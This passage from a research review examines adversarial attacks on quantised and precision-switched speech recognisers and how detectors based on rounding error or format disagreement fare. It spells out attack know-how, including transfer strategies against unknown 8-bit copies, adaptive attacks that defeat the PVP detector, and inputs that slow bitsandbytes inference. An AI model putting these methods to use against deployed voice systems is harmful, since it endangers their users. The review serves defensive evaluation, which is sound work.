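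*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) tests a defence for Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 in increasingly demanding stages. The defence passes the recording through a neural codec, which quantises a compressed form of the sound, and leaves the recogniser unchanged. The study first compares projected gradient descent (PGD) with random noise, to check that the damage comes from the attack and not just from added noise. It then uses PGD without knowledge of the codec, BPDA combined with EOT, and finally an attack built around the codec's own quantisation. A W8A8 recogniser needs a similar sequence of tests.

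### What goes wrong in an 8-bit test

*David and Goliath* illustrates the problem because its networks use the right number format but take images as input instead of speech. It covers three networks for microcontrollers, the very small processors in household devices and sensors. The study used post-training quantisation to represent both weights and activations with 8 or 16 bits, in the format of TensorFlow Lite Micro, a library for such chips. Two of the three networks come from a benchmark that also includes sound tasks, but the study tested only images.

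The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under five attacks that need no access to the model's internals. Without an attack, the 32-bit network scored 88.3% and the 8-bit network 87.5%. "Transferred" means that the attacker made the perturbation on the 32-bit network.

| Attack | 32-bit network | 8-bit network, attacked directly | 8-bit network, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
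| Square, limit on total size | 47.3% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Square, limit on each pixel | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |

The 8-bit network seems unaffected by a direct ZOO attack. The average perturbation was 0.00 by every measure, so the attack found nothing to change. Yet perturbations made against the 32-bit network reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 39.6%, so harmful perturbations existed. The Square attack, which adds random square patches and keeps those that increase the error, shows the same pattern. *David and Goliath* attributes both results to gradient masking. The study estimated gradients by making small changes to the input and found that 88.2% were zero in the 8-bit network, compared with 70.2% in the 32-bit one.

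The Boundary and GeoDA attacks, which use only the model's final decision and search along the boundary between labels, showed the opposite pattern. They defeated the 8-bit network directly but transferred poorly. A tester who had tried only a direct ZOO attack, or only a transferred Boundary attack, would have judged this network fairly safe.

The Boundary attack needed a larger perturbation for the 8-bit network than for the 32-bit one, with an average length (the square root of the summed squared changes) of 1.38 compared with 0.19. *David and Goliath* takes such differences as evidence that quantisation moves the decision boundary further away, but its own transfer results weaken this explanation. Perturbations from a Carlini–Wagner attack on the 32-bit network reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 5.6%, although their average length was 0.26, about a fifth of the Boundary attack's.

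The next table shows accuracy for white-box attacks made on the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network and transferred to its quantised versions.

| Attack | Average length | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, minimises length | 0.08 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| Elastic-net | 0.09 | 0.0% | 36.7% | 68.7% |
| AutoAttack | 0.17 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
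| Carlini–Wagner, minimises largest change | 0.26 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| JSMA, changes few pixels strongly | 0.73 | 0.0% | 22.4% | 34.0% |

Apart from JSMA, the smallest perturbations fail most often, and a moderate increase in size restores nearly all of the attack's power. Rounding at the input probably accounts for much of this. Each attacked image was rounded to the network's number format before being submitted. CIFAR-10 images already consist of 8-bit values, so on a matching grid any change smaller than half a step, about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, disappears before the first layer. Spread over 3,072 values, a perturbation of length 0.08 has a root-mean-square size of 0.0014, less than half a step, while one of length 0.26 has a size of 0.0047, more than a whole step. In a related test with PGD, the 8-bit network's accuracy fell in sudden drops as the perturbation grew, which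 also fits this explanation.

A recogniser that computes its spectral features in floating point has no such filter on the waveform. Even if it rounds the features to 8 bits, the features of clean speech do not fall exactly on 8-bit values. Speech models may therefore not share these image networks' resistance to the smallest perturbations.

Input rounding does not explain the failures at 16 bits, where the steps are 256 times finer. Those perturbations probably stopped so close to the boundary that a slight change in the calculation made them fail. *David and Goliath* instead points to differences in gradient direction. For two of the three networks, it reports a cosine similarity of 0.00 between the gradients of the 32-bit and quantised versions, meaning they are unrelated. This is hard to reconcile with the Carlini–Wagner attack in the fifth row, which used 32-bit gradients and still left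 the 16-bit network with 0.3% accuracy.

The study included no white-box attack directly on the quantised networks. According to the study, their number format rules out both exact gradients and the straight-through estimator, because the split between whole and fractional bits varies even within a layer. But an attacker who knows the scaling factors could reproduce the rounding in ordinary floating-point software and apply the estimator there, much as in quantisation-aware training. The published accuracies are therefore upper limits on the networks' robustness.

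Adding defences did not stop attacks from transferring either. The study retrained the 32-bit networks with four defences, including three kinds of adversarial training, and then quantised them. For the two attacks that transferred best, effectiveness fell by at most 17.2% between the 32-bit and the quantised networks, compared with at most 5.6% without a defence. Defences that worked at 32 bits generally still worked after quantisation, but some defences that seemed to protect an 8-bit network failed at higher precision.

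### Quantised models for speech commands

The most direct evidence from audio suggests that quantised models are more fragile. In *Countering Acoustic Adversarial Attacks in Microphone-equipped Smart Home Devices*, Bhattacharya, Manousakas and colleagues (2020) trained five convolutional networks. Three recognise ten spoken commands, such as "yes", "stop" and "left", as well as silence and words outside the list, in a collection of about 105,000 one-second clips. The other two identify 19 kinds of surroundings, such as a bus or a café, from three-second clips of background sound. All five choose a single label for each clip, so none transcribes sentences.

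| Task | Input to the network | Convolutional layers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech commands | Waveform | 5 | 11.7 MB |
| Speech commands | Log-mel features | 3 | 20.2 MB |
| Speech commands | Log-mel features | 2 | 1.8 MB |
| Surroundings | Waveform | 5 | 19.7 MB |
| Surroundings | Log-mel features | 3 | 33.3 MB |

The attacks changed each sample of the digital waveform by at most ε, on a scale where full volume is 1. Bhattacharya and colleagues used limits of 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05, or roughly 33, 164, 328 and 1,638 units on the 16-bit scale. They describe the smallest as virtually inaudible. The white-box attacks, FGSM and 20-step PGD, were both untargeted. The black-box attack, which had targeted and untargeted versions, estimated gradients by querying the model 2,560 times per clip with random variations of the recording.

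The floating-point models' error rates rose with ε and reached 100% in the worst cases. At the larger values of ε, the recognisers were unusable for both tasks. The black-box attacks also succeeded against all five floating-point models. Bhattacharya and colleagues plot the error for each ε but do not list the values.

They then compressed the models in two separate ways. The low-rank method replaces a large weight matrix with a product of smaller ones, without rounding any values. It reduced accuracy by less than 2% relative to the original models, and the compressed models still failed under FGSM and PGD at the larger limits.

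Bhattacharya and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of trained models to 16, 8 or 4 bits, without retraining. They used a small sample of recordings to set one scaling factor per layer for the weights and another for the activations. They call this "dynamic fixed-point", but the factors do not change from one recording to the next, so it is a form of static quantisation. The 8-bit version is the most similar published model to a W8A8 recogniser.

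At 16 bits, the error under FGSM and PGD stayed close to the unquantised model's, but at 8 and 4 bits the models became more vulnerable. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that rounding had reduced the models' capacity, the range of functions they can represent.

This comparison covers only an already compressed version of the waveform model for speech commands, at ε = 0.001. It does not include the clean error at each precision, so rounding alone may account for some of the increase. The paper also does not specify whether the attack used a straight-through estimator or the gradients of the unquantised model. But if masked gradients had weakened the attack, the quantised model would have looked safer, so this uncertainty cannot easily explain why the 8-bit model did worse.

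### Noise during compression, with adversarial training

Bhattacharya and colleagues also developed a more robust form of low-rank compression. They factor each weight matrix as U · diag(s) · V, where the numbers in s set the strength of each component, and add random noise to s after every training step. When the model runs, it makes several predictions with different noise and averages them. About three predictions were enough for good accuracy on clean recordings.

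Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

α · (classification loss) + β · (disagreement between the noisy copies) + γ · (difference between clean and attacked outputs)

The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The third term is a form of adversarial training that uses a new FGSM or PGD perturbation for every batch of recordings.

The method defended against FGSM better than defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another, and better than adding attacked recordings to the training data. It also did better than an earlier method that adds noise to the inputs and activations. The method kept its advantage over ordinary training under black-box attacks, and its accuracy on clean speech remained good. Its protection against PGD weakened as ε grew.

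The weaker result under PGD calls for some caution. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute part of the protection to randomness that makes gradients hard to estimate, the difficulty that EOT removes. The attack they use in training already averages over the noisy copies, but they report no test that averages over many more draws. They do show that the loss changes much less around an example recording after robust training, which suggests that at least some of the improvement is real. The improvement comes from noise and adversarial training, so it is not evidence that 8-bit rounding protects a model.

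### Ternary models and Jacobian regularisation

Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues (2023) make much stronger claims in *Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks*. They used QKeras, a library for quantisation-aware training, to build a network with mostly ternary (three-valued) weights. During training, the method randomly selects a growing share of the weights to round, favouring those with the smallest rounding error. The finished network takes up 410 kilobytes, compared with about 4.5 megabytes at full precision.

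The audio task was to recognise "yes", "no" and the digits from zero to nine. The comparison model, DS-CNN, is a small convolutional network from a standard benchmark for low-power devices. The table shows accuracy under attack on 2,400 digital recordings.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Square | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN | 89.1% | 15.0% | 15.4% | 15.1% | 14.7% |
| Ternary QKeras model | 94.8% | 94.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 95.4% |

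Several details suggest that the ternary network looks almost immune because the attacks failed. Accuracy under the Boundary attack is higher than on clean speech, although this attack should keep searching until it finds a wrong label. The Square attack could change each input value by up to 0.6. If the audio features lie between 0 and 1, as the study's image inputs do, changes of that size should destroy much of the speech. Ayaz and colleagues do not explain how FGSM and PGD obtained gradients through the rounded layers, and they do not report testing attacks transferred from a full-precision copy. Ten-fold cross-validation, which repeats the experiment on different divisions of the data, gave fairly consistent results, but masked gradients would also make an attack fail consistently.

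The compared models also differ in more than rounding. DS-CNN has a different architecture, and Ayaz and colleagues do not report how their own full-precision audio model performed under attack. They tested an 8-bit version only on clean speech, where it scored 85.6%, compared with 89.5% at full precision and 94.8% for the ternary network. Accuracy falls and then rises as the rounding becomes coarser, so training evidently had a large influence.

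Ayaz and colleagues attribute the robustness to Jacobian regularisation. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of slopes that describes how each output changes with each input. The regulariser adds the sum of its squared entries to the training objective:

total loss = classification loss + λ · ‖J(x)‖²

A small perturbation has less effect when the slopes are smaller. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) adds a penalty on large slopes in a second phase of training and reports better resistance to FGSM, DeepFool and JSMA on images. Combining the penalty with adversarial training improved resistance further.

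QKeras does not include this penalty explicitly, but Ayaz and colleagues argue that it is present anyway because training passes errors backwards through each layer's Jacobian. Backpropagation does this in every neural network, including those that fail under attack, and multiplying by a matrix does not make its entries smaller. The argument therefore does not establish that QKeras regularises the Jacobian. Rounding noise during training may still have a similar effect, but showing that would require measuring the trained models' Jacobians.

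A follow-up by Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues (2025), *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, repeats this theoretical argument. For speech commands, it claims an average advantage over DS-CNN under black-box attacks. In *David and Goliath*, black-box attacks failed on the 8-bit networks but transferred perturbations succeeded, so the claim needs a transfer test before it can count as evidence of robustness.

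### Transfer from one precision to another

Transfer is the most practical threat to a quantised recogniser built from a public model. Research on other networks suggests that how well attacks transfer depends on the size of the perturbation and the precision of the target. *Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that transfer to quantised networks fell to as little as 52.05% as perturbations became subtler. The quantised networks were otherwise almost as robust as the originals (98.6% to 99.7%). *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2018) compared quantisation with pruning, which removes weights. According to a summary by Bhattacharya and colleagues, attacks on images still transferred after pruning, while transfer after quantisation depended strongly on precision.

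For audio, Bhattacharya and colleagues measured transfer between different architectures but reported no results for transfer between bit widths. They made perturbations on each of the three speech-command models and tested them on the other two, with ε = 0.1. The table shows the error rates for PGD.

| Perturbation made on | Waveform model | Log-mel model | Small log-mel model |
|---|---|---|---|
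| Waveform model | 100.0% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| Log-mel model | 84.6% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Small log-mel model | 64.6% | 91.0% | 100.0% |

FGSM perturbations caused less error than PGD on the model they were computed on (80% to 88%), but they transferred better from the small log-mel model to the waveform model, where they caused an error of 82.2%. PGD's repeated steps can fit a perturbation too closely to one model. An attacker who expects an unknown quantised copy may therefore do better by taking fewer steps, or by averaging over several models, than by optimising fully against the original.

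These models differ in size, layers and type of input, whereas post-training quantisation preserves all three, so a quantised copy should be an easier target than a different network. However, the perturbation limit of 0.1 is 100 times the one in the quantisation test, so the results do not show whether quiet perturbations survive 8-bit rounding.

Attacks on Whisper can also transfer between models that differ in more than precision. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that changes speech features and then turns them back into sound with a vocoder, a network that synthesises speech. Whisper-large had a word error rate (WER) of 52.96% on recordings made this way using Whisper-small. The recordings also transferred to CTC recognisers, where most other attacks in the comparison left the WER close to its level on clean audio. The study did not test different bit widths, but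 an attack that transfers from Whisper-small to a much larger model probably does not depend on details as fine as an 8-bit step.

### No direct test of a modern W8A8 recogniser

A search of preprints published since June 2024 found no adversarial test of a W8A8 version of Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 or Conformer (a recogniser that combines convolution and attention). It also found none for a speech-language model, which combines speech input with a large language model. The search was narrow, so such a test may exist. Feng et al. and Söhler et al. measured how 8-bit rounding affects ordinary transcription but did not attack the models. Pizarro et al. attacked modern recognisers, but in FP32, FP16 and BF16.

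The most closely related studies give little reason to expect quantisation to protect speech recognition models. Bhattacharya and colleagues found an 8-bit speech-command model more vulnerable to white-box attack, and the strongest transferred attacks in *David and Goliath* reduced an 8-bit image network's accuracy to less than 10%. Quantisation could still disrupt an attack that must produce a long target sentence more than one that needs only a single wrong label.

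This would be straightforward to test with existing methods. A researcher could attack the public floating-point Whisper with several safety margins and run the resulting audio through a W8A8 copy. Where the attack failed, they could continue optimising on a simulation of that copy, using the straight-through estimator. The final score should come from the integer library that runs on the device, because a simulation may round intermediate sums differently. A useful comparison would allow equally loud perturbations against the floating-point and W8A8 models and report the WER against both the true sentence and the attacker's target. The muting clips of Raina and colleagues would be an easy first trial, since one clip works on many recordings.

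### Attacks that make 8-bit models slower

Quantisation can also create a weakness that the full-precision model does not have. *QuantAttack* (2023) targets the resource use, rather than the answers, of vision transformers that use dynamic quantisation. This method adapts the calculation to each input, and its designers assume that typical inputs need little extra work. *QuantAttack* produces inputs that break this assumption, so the model runs more slowly and uses more memory and energy.

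In one widely used form of 8-bit inference, available in the bitsandbytes library, the amount of 16-bit computation depends on the input. To stop a few very large activations from reducing the precision of the rest, the library finds columns of the activation matrix that contain a value above a threshold. It multiplies those columns at 16 bits and the rest at 8 bits, then adds the results. In Whisper-small's main layers, the activation matrix has 768 columns. If eight contain a value above the threshold, about 1% of the multiplication runs at 16 bits. An input that produces one such value in each of 384 columns would move half of the multiplication to 16 bits and add the work of separating and converting the numbers.

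Söhler and colleagues tested Whisper-small with bitsandbytes, so this kind of inference is a realistic option for speech. Whisper's transformer layers expose it to the same mechanism in principle, but results from images do not show how much an audio attack could slow it down. An attacker would have to create the large activations through the waveform and log-mel features, which may be harder than changing pixels directly.

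Fully static W8A8 inference prevents this attack because it performs the same integer operations whatever the activation values. Whisper's running time would still depend on the recording, because its decoder continues until it produces an end marker. A perturbation that delays the marker could therefore increase the computation required at any precision.

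## Changing numerical precision to disrupt or detect an attack

A perturbation optimised for one number format may fail when the same model runs in another, especially if it only just crosses the original decision boundary. A recogniser that always runs as a W8A8 model gains little from this, because an attacker can build a matching copy. A system that can run in several formats can pick one at random for each recording, so the attacker does not know which one to optimise for. It can also transcribe a recording in more than one format and treat disagreement between the transcripts as a sign of attack.

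Two studies have tried changing numerical precision as a defence on speech. One rounded activations to between 1 and 9 bits, and the other switched among FP32, FP16 and BF16. Neither tested a recogniser with 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8).

### Earlier work on images

*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) combined, by vote, one full-precision image classifier with two whose weights and activations had at most 4 bits. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 13.4% to 48.5%, but under projected gradient descent (PGD) only from 10.7% to 13.6%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) then broke the defence simply by averaging the three networks' probabilities and running 100 steps of PGD on the average. Accuracy fell to 1.5%, even though the perturbation limit was less than a third of the one Sen and colleagues used.

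*Double-Win Quant* (2021) needs only one network, which it rounds to different precisions after adversarial training. Attacks made at one precision transferred poorly to the others, so the method picks a precision at random, both in training and in use. The paper reports a large gain in robustness over full-precision networks, but its method builds on adversarial training, which neither of the speech studies used. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) proposes specialised hardware for switching precision at random, to improve both robustness and efficiency.

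### Detecting attacks from rounding errors

In *Detecting Adversarial Audio via Activation Quantization Error*, Liu and Ditzler (2020) used rounding only to detect attacks. They ran each recording through DeepSpeech twice, once at full precision and once with rounded activations, and compared the transcripts. They kept the weights at full precision and did not train the model further to adapt it to the rounding.

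The rounding clips each activation at a fixed cap and then divides the remaining range into 2ᵏ levels, where k is the number of bits. DeepSpeech has five fully connected layers and one recurrent layer, which reads the recording forwards and backwards. Liu and Ditzler set the bit width separately for the fully connected layers (k₁) and the recurrent layer (k₂). Each width can be 1 to 9 bits, which gives 81 combinations.

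They measured the difference between the transcripts as a character error rate (CER), using the full-precision transcript as the reference, so they didn't need to know what the speaker really said. For example, if the full-precision model outputs "hello google" and the rounded model outputs "hallo good", two letters have changed and two are missing. The reference has 12 characters including the space, so the CER is 33%.

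The detector needs some clean recordings and attacked versions of them, which it divides into a training set and a validation set. It then works as follows:

1. For each pair of bit widths, compute the CER of every training recording.
2. Set the threshold δ halfway between the highest CER among the clean recordings and the lowest among the attacked ones.
3. Use this threshold to classify the validation recordings, and record the accuracy.
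4. Keep the bit widths and threshold with the highest accuracy.
5. Flag a new recording as adversarial if its CER is at least δ.

If the highest clean CER is 0.30 and the lowest attacked CER is 0.50, the threshold is 0.40. The rule depends on two recordings, so an outlier can move the threshold far. One clean recording with a CER of 1.20 would raise it to 0.85, and the detector would miss many attacks. The validation step gives some protection because it can reject a pair of bit widths for which this happens.

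### Results on 100 clips

Liu and Ditzler used 100 clips from Mozilla Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings. The clips lasted 1.73 to 7.8 seconds. The attacker's target phrase depended on the length of the clip, from "hello google" for the shortest to "hello google please cancel my medical appointment" for the longest.

Three attacks produced the adversarial audio. The Carlini–Wagner attack is white-box. Yakura and Sakuma's attack allows for the noise and filtering from playing the sound through a loudspeaker. Taori and colleagues' attack is black-box and combines gradient estimation with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and selects candidate perturbations.

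All three kinds of adversarial audio had a higher average CER than clean audio, but the gap depended on the bit widths and the attack. The largest gap was about 0.5 for Carlini–Wagner, 0.6 for Taori and colleagues, and 12 for Yakura and Sakuma. CER can exceed 1 only if the rounded model inserts extra characters, so a value around 12 means it produced far more text than the full-precision model. Rounding also affected clean speech, whose average CER reached about 1.4 at the worst bit widths.

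The main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The table gives results with 10% of the data used for tuning, or five clips each for training and validation, averaged over 50 random selections. Recall is the share of adversarial recordings that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

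| Attack | Precision | Recall | AUC, 10% for tuning | AUC, 80% for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 90.7% | 91.9% | 0.953 | 0.975 |
| Yakura and Sakuma | 96.0% | 92.4% | 0.977 | 0.998 |
| Taori and colleagues | 91.1% | 91.9% | 0.963 | 0.994 |

More tuning data improved the AUC only moderately, so the difference between clean and attacked audio does not seem to depend on a lucky choice among the 81 combinations. Because Liu and Ditzler do not report which bit widths the search selected, the results do not show whether 8-bit activations would be enough.

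These precision figures would be lower in everyday use, where attacks are rare, because the test had as many attacked recordings as clean ones. For Carlini–Wagner, the precision and recall in the table imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 9% of clean recordings. At that rate, if one recording in 1,000 were adversarial, the detector would raise about 94 false alarms for each attack, so about 1% of its alarms would be correct. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks.

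The detector was also tuned on the same attack it then had to detect, an advantage that a real system may lack. Liu and Ditzler do not report tuning it on one attack and testing it on another. Since the widest gap was about 20 times larger for Yakura and Sakuma's attack than for the others, a threshold that suits one attack could be far too high for another.

They also did not test an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about the detector could optimise the perturbation so that both the full-precision and the rounded model output the target sentence. The CER between the transcripts would then be zero. The straight-through estimator makes this optimisation possible despite the rounding.

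The detector also needs a full-precision model for comparison, which a small device may be unable to run.

### Switching among floating-point formats

Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP), which Pizarro and colleagues proposed in 2026, changes the number format of the whole calculation. It uses a software setting to run one set of trained weights in FP32, FP16 or BF16, all of which graphics processors support, so it needs no further training or second model. The setting does not control every operation, however, because the hardware often multiplies numbers in a 16-bit format but adds the products in FP32.

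With PVP, a system can defend against attacks by picking one of the three formats at random for each recording, or detect an attack by transcribing the recording in all three and comparing the results. Both uses assume that changing the format alters the transcript of adversarial audio more than that of clean speech.

Pizarro and colleagues tested this on four kinds of recogniser: a CTC model built on wav2vec 2.0, a Transformer, Whisper, and an older encoder-decoder design with recurrent layers, which they call seq2seq. They trained a version of each recogniser in each of the three formats on English speech from LibriSpeech, and did the same for the CTC and seq2seq models on German speech from Common Voice. They then ran each of the 18 resulting models in all three formats. The table shows the word error rate (WER) against the true sentences for some of the English models on clean recordings.

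| Model and training format | Run in FP32 | Run in FP16 | Run in BF16 | Random format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC, FP32 | 2.04% | 2.04% | 2.05% | 2.04% |
| Whisper, FP32 | 2.03% | 2.03% | 2.03% | 2.03% |
| seq2seq, FP32 | 2.80% | 2.80% | 3.49% | 3.03% |
| seq2seq, FP16 | 2.87% | 2.92% | 5.75% | 3.84% |
| seq2seq, BF16 | 2.65% | 2.66% | 2.68% | 2.66% |

The CTC, Transformer and Whisper models transcribed clean speech almost equally well in every format. The seq2seq results include clear exceptions, although Pizarro and colleagues describe the changes as minimal for all the models. The WER of the seq2seq model trained in FP16 almost doubled when it ran in BF16, and the share of sentences with at least one error rose from 32% to 59%. On harder recordings, its WER rose from 8.72% to 11.97%. The version trained in BF16 did not have this problem, so training in the coarsest format may be a simple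 remedy. The losses were smaller in German, where the largest was again for the seq2seq model trained in FP16, whose WER rose from 13.21% to 13.86% in BF16.

### How much of the attacker's sentence survives

To test the defence, Pizarro and colleagues attacked 100 clean LibriSpeech recordings for each model. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack for 4,000 steps in the model's own training format, then fed the same digital file to the model in the other formats. The next table shows the WER against the attacker's target and how many of the 100 recordings still produced the target sentence exactly.

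| Model and attack format | Run in FP32 | Run in FP16 | Run in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC, FP32 | 0.00% (100) | 6.38% (72) | 25.72% (17) |
| CTC, FP16 | 3.29% (85) | 0.00% (100) | 25.93% (17) |
| CTC, BF16 | 19.55% (30) | 18.93% (33) | 0.00% (100) |
| Whisper, FP32 | 0.00% (100) | 79.48% (28) | 66.14% (39) |
| Whisper, FP16 | 28.69% (69) | 10.36% (92) | 44.42% (57) |
| Whisper, BF16 | 63.35% (37) | 92.63% (12) | 0.00% (100) |

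WER here is measured against the attacker's target text, so a higher WER means only that the attack was less successful. When the CTC model ran in FP16, attacks made in FP32 had a WER of 6.38%, so most of the attacker's words still appeared in the transcript, and 72 of the 100 attacks produced the target exactly. BF16 prevented 83 exact matches, but about three-quarters of the attacker's words remained. A voice assistant that accepts approximate wording might still carry out such a command.

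Failed attacks on Whisper missed their targets by more than failed attacks on the CTC model. If the failed sentences were of average length, an attack on the CTC model that failed in BF16 had errors in about 30% of the target's words. Attacks on Whisper that failed in FP16 produced more errors than the target had words. This fits the difference in decoding, since one changed token can change the rest of Whisper's transcript. The new sentence could be the true one or another wrong one. Pizarro and colleagues do not report the WER against the true sentences for adversarial audio, so their results do not show that changing the format ever restores what the speaker said.

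The cause of the failures is also uncertain. For the CTC model, the pattern follows the formats' precision. Attacks transferred well between FP32 and FP16, but poorly to or from BF16, which is coarser than both. Pizarro and colleagues suggest that perturbations made in BF16 exploit its wide spacing and become unstable on a finer grid. Whisper fits this explanation less well. Attacks made in FP32 survived less often in FP16 than in BF16, although FP16 is closer to FP32 in precision.

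The loudness of the perturbation is a better clue to whether an attack survives a change in precision. Pizarro and colleagues also ran a psychoacoustic attack, which started from the Carlini–Wagner perturbations and made them louder overall for some models and quieter for others. For all nine CTC, Transformer and Whisper models, the louder attack kept more exact matches in both of the other formats.

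The segmental signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of attacks on the FP32 Transformer was 28.4 dB with Carlini–Wagner and 24.8 dB with the psychoacoustic attack, so the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were quieter. When the model ran in FP16, 65 of the Carlini–Wagner perturbations and 93 of the psychoacoustic ones still produced the target sentence. The two attacks differ in more than loudness, so this comparison is not conclusive, but it is consistent with the quietest perturbations failing because they only just succeed in FP32. It also suggests that some attacks made for one format can work in another even when the attacker did not design them to.

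### Random formats and repeated attempts

Choosing the numerical format at random gives an average of these results. Against Carlini–Wagner attacks made in FP32, it stopped the model from producing the exact target sentence in 43.8% of trials for Whisper and 38.9% for the CTC model, so more than half of the attacks worked on the first attempt.

Repetition helps the attacker further. Suppose that a perturbation works only in the format in which the attacker made it, and that the system draws one of three formats independently for each recording. The probability that at least one of n attempts meets the right format is

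1 − (2/3)ⁿ

This comes to about 70% for three attempts and 98% for ten. These figures are an original calculation, and they understate the risk for the many perturbations that also work in a second format. The system could keep one format for a whole session to prevent repeated draws, but a perturbation that worked in that format would then succeed every time.

### Detecting disagreement between formats

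The detector in PVP calculates a precision-diversity score. With K formats, and f₁(x) to f_K(x) as the transcripts of recording x, the score is

D(x) = 2 / (K(K − 1)) · Σ WER(fᵢ(x), fⱼ(x))

where the sum covers every pair of formats once. With three formats there are three pairs, and the score is their average WER. If FP32 and FP16 both give "open the front door" and BF16 gives "open a front floor", the three WERs are 0%, 50% and 50%, and the score is 33%.

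Pizarro and colleagues computed this score for 200 clean LibriSpeech recordings, fitted a normal distribution to the results, and treated recordings far from that distribution as adversarial. Unlike the DeepSpeech detector, this one needs no attack examples for tuning. Clean speech usually scored close to zero. For the CTC model trained in FP32, the mean was 0.17 and the standard deviation 1.75. Since the score cannot be negative, a standard deviation about ten times the mean implies many zeros and a few large values. A normal distribution describes such data poorly, so anyone using the detector should set the threshold by counting false alarms on clean speech instead.

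The study compared PVP with three other detectors. Noise flooding adds random noise until the transcript changes, on the assumption that adversarial transcripts change with less noise. Temporal dependency transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks whether the result matches the start of the full transcript. DistriBlock examines the probabilities the recogniser gives to each possible token, since adversarial audio tends to make the recogniser less certain. The table shows the AUC for Carlini–Wagner and psychoacoustic attacks combined.

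| Model and format | PVP | Noise flooding | Temporal dependency | DistriBlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC, FP32 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| seq2seq, FP32 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| seq2seq, BF16 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Transformer, FP32 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Whisper, FP32 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Whisper, FP16 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

PVP had the highest AUC for only one of the 12 English models, the seq2seq model trained in BF16, and tied with DistriBlock for another. It was the weakest of the four detectors on all the Transformer and Whisper models. However, it took 0.08 seconds per recording on a graphics processor, compared with 7.36 seconds for noise flooding, and it worked on utterances of one or two words, on which temporal dependency failed. It also needs only the transcripts, whereas DistriBlock needs token probabilities, which a commercial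 service may not provide.

Pizarro and colleagues attribute the weaker results for Transformer and Whisper to large-scale pretraining and to the mix of numerical formats these models already use. The transfer results suggest a simpler reason, which is that some perturbations produce the target sentence in all three formats. The transcripts then agree and the score is zero, as it is for clean speech. For the FP32 Transformer, the psychoacoustic perturbations usually still worked after a change of format, and PVP's AUC against them was only 0.64, compared with 0.86 against the Carlini–Wagner perturbations, which transferred less often.

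### An attacker who optimises for every format

An informed attacker can aim for this agreement directly. In the adaptive attack that Pizarro and colleagues tested, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖ + c · (1/3) · Σₚ ℓ(fₚ(x + δ), t)

where fₚ is the recogniser running in format p, t is the target sentence, and the sum covers all three formats. The attacker cannot compute gradients of the detection score, because the score compares finished transcripts. But if the model outputs the target in every format, the score is zero without any need to optimise it.

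Pizarro and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on three German CTC models, using 100 recordings for each. Every attack produced the exact target sentence. PVP's AUC fell from 0.86–0.94 to 0.47–0.48, no better than guessing. Random switching also fails because the attacker no longer needs to know the format.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* points out that an attack with no limit on loudness should always succeed eventually, if only by drowning out the speech. A 100% success rate is therefore less informative than how much more distortion the attack needs to beat the defence. The next table compares the segmental SNR of the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack with that of the adaptive attack on PVP. Lower values mean a louder perturbation.

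| German CTC model | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack on PVP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 18.96 dB | 18.00 dB | 0.96 dB |
| FP16 | 19.74 dB | 17.39 dB | 2.35 dB |
| BF16 | 20.04 dB | 18.79 dB | 1.25 dB |

The attacker thus had to make the perturbation about 1 to 2 dB louder to defeat PVP. Even this increase may be an overestimate, because the adaptive attack ran for 1,000 steps and the ordinary one for 4,000, and a longer search might find a quieter perturbation.

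Temporal dependency, the detector that both speech studies used for comparison, was similarly easy to defeat. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes an attack that fooled both the recogniser and this detector in every case. The median peak of the perturbation rose from 41 to 46 units on the 16-bit scale, an increase of about 1 dB. The higher AUC that Liu and Ditzler report against ordinary attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well their own detector would withstand an informed attacker.

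### Combining precision with uncertainty

Pizarro and colleagues also combined PVP with DistriBlock. For each output step, DistriBlock calculates the entropy of the token probabilities,

H = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ

and averages it over the recording. The entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when several tokens are about equally likely. An attack that barely reaches its target sentence tends to leave high entropy.

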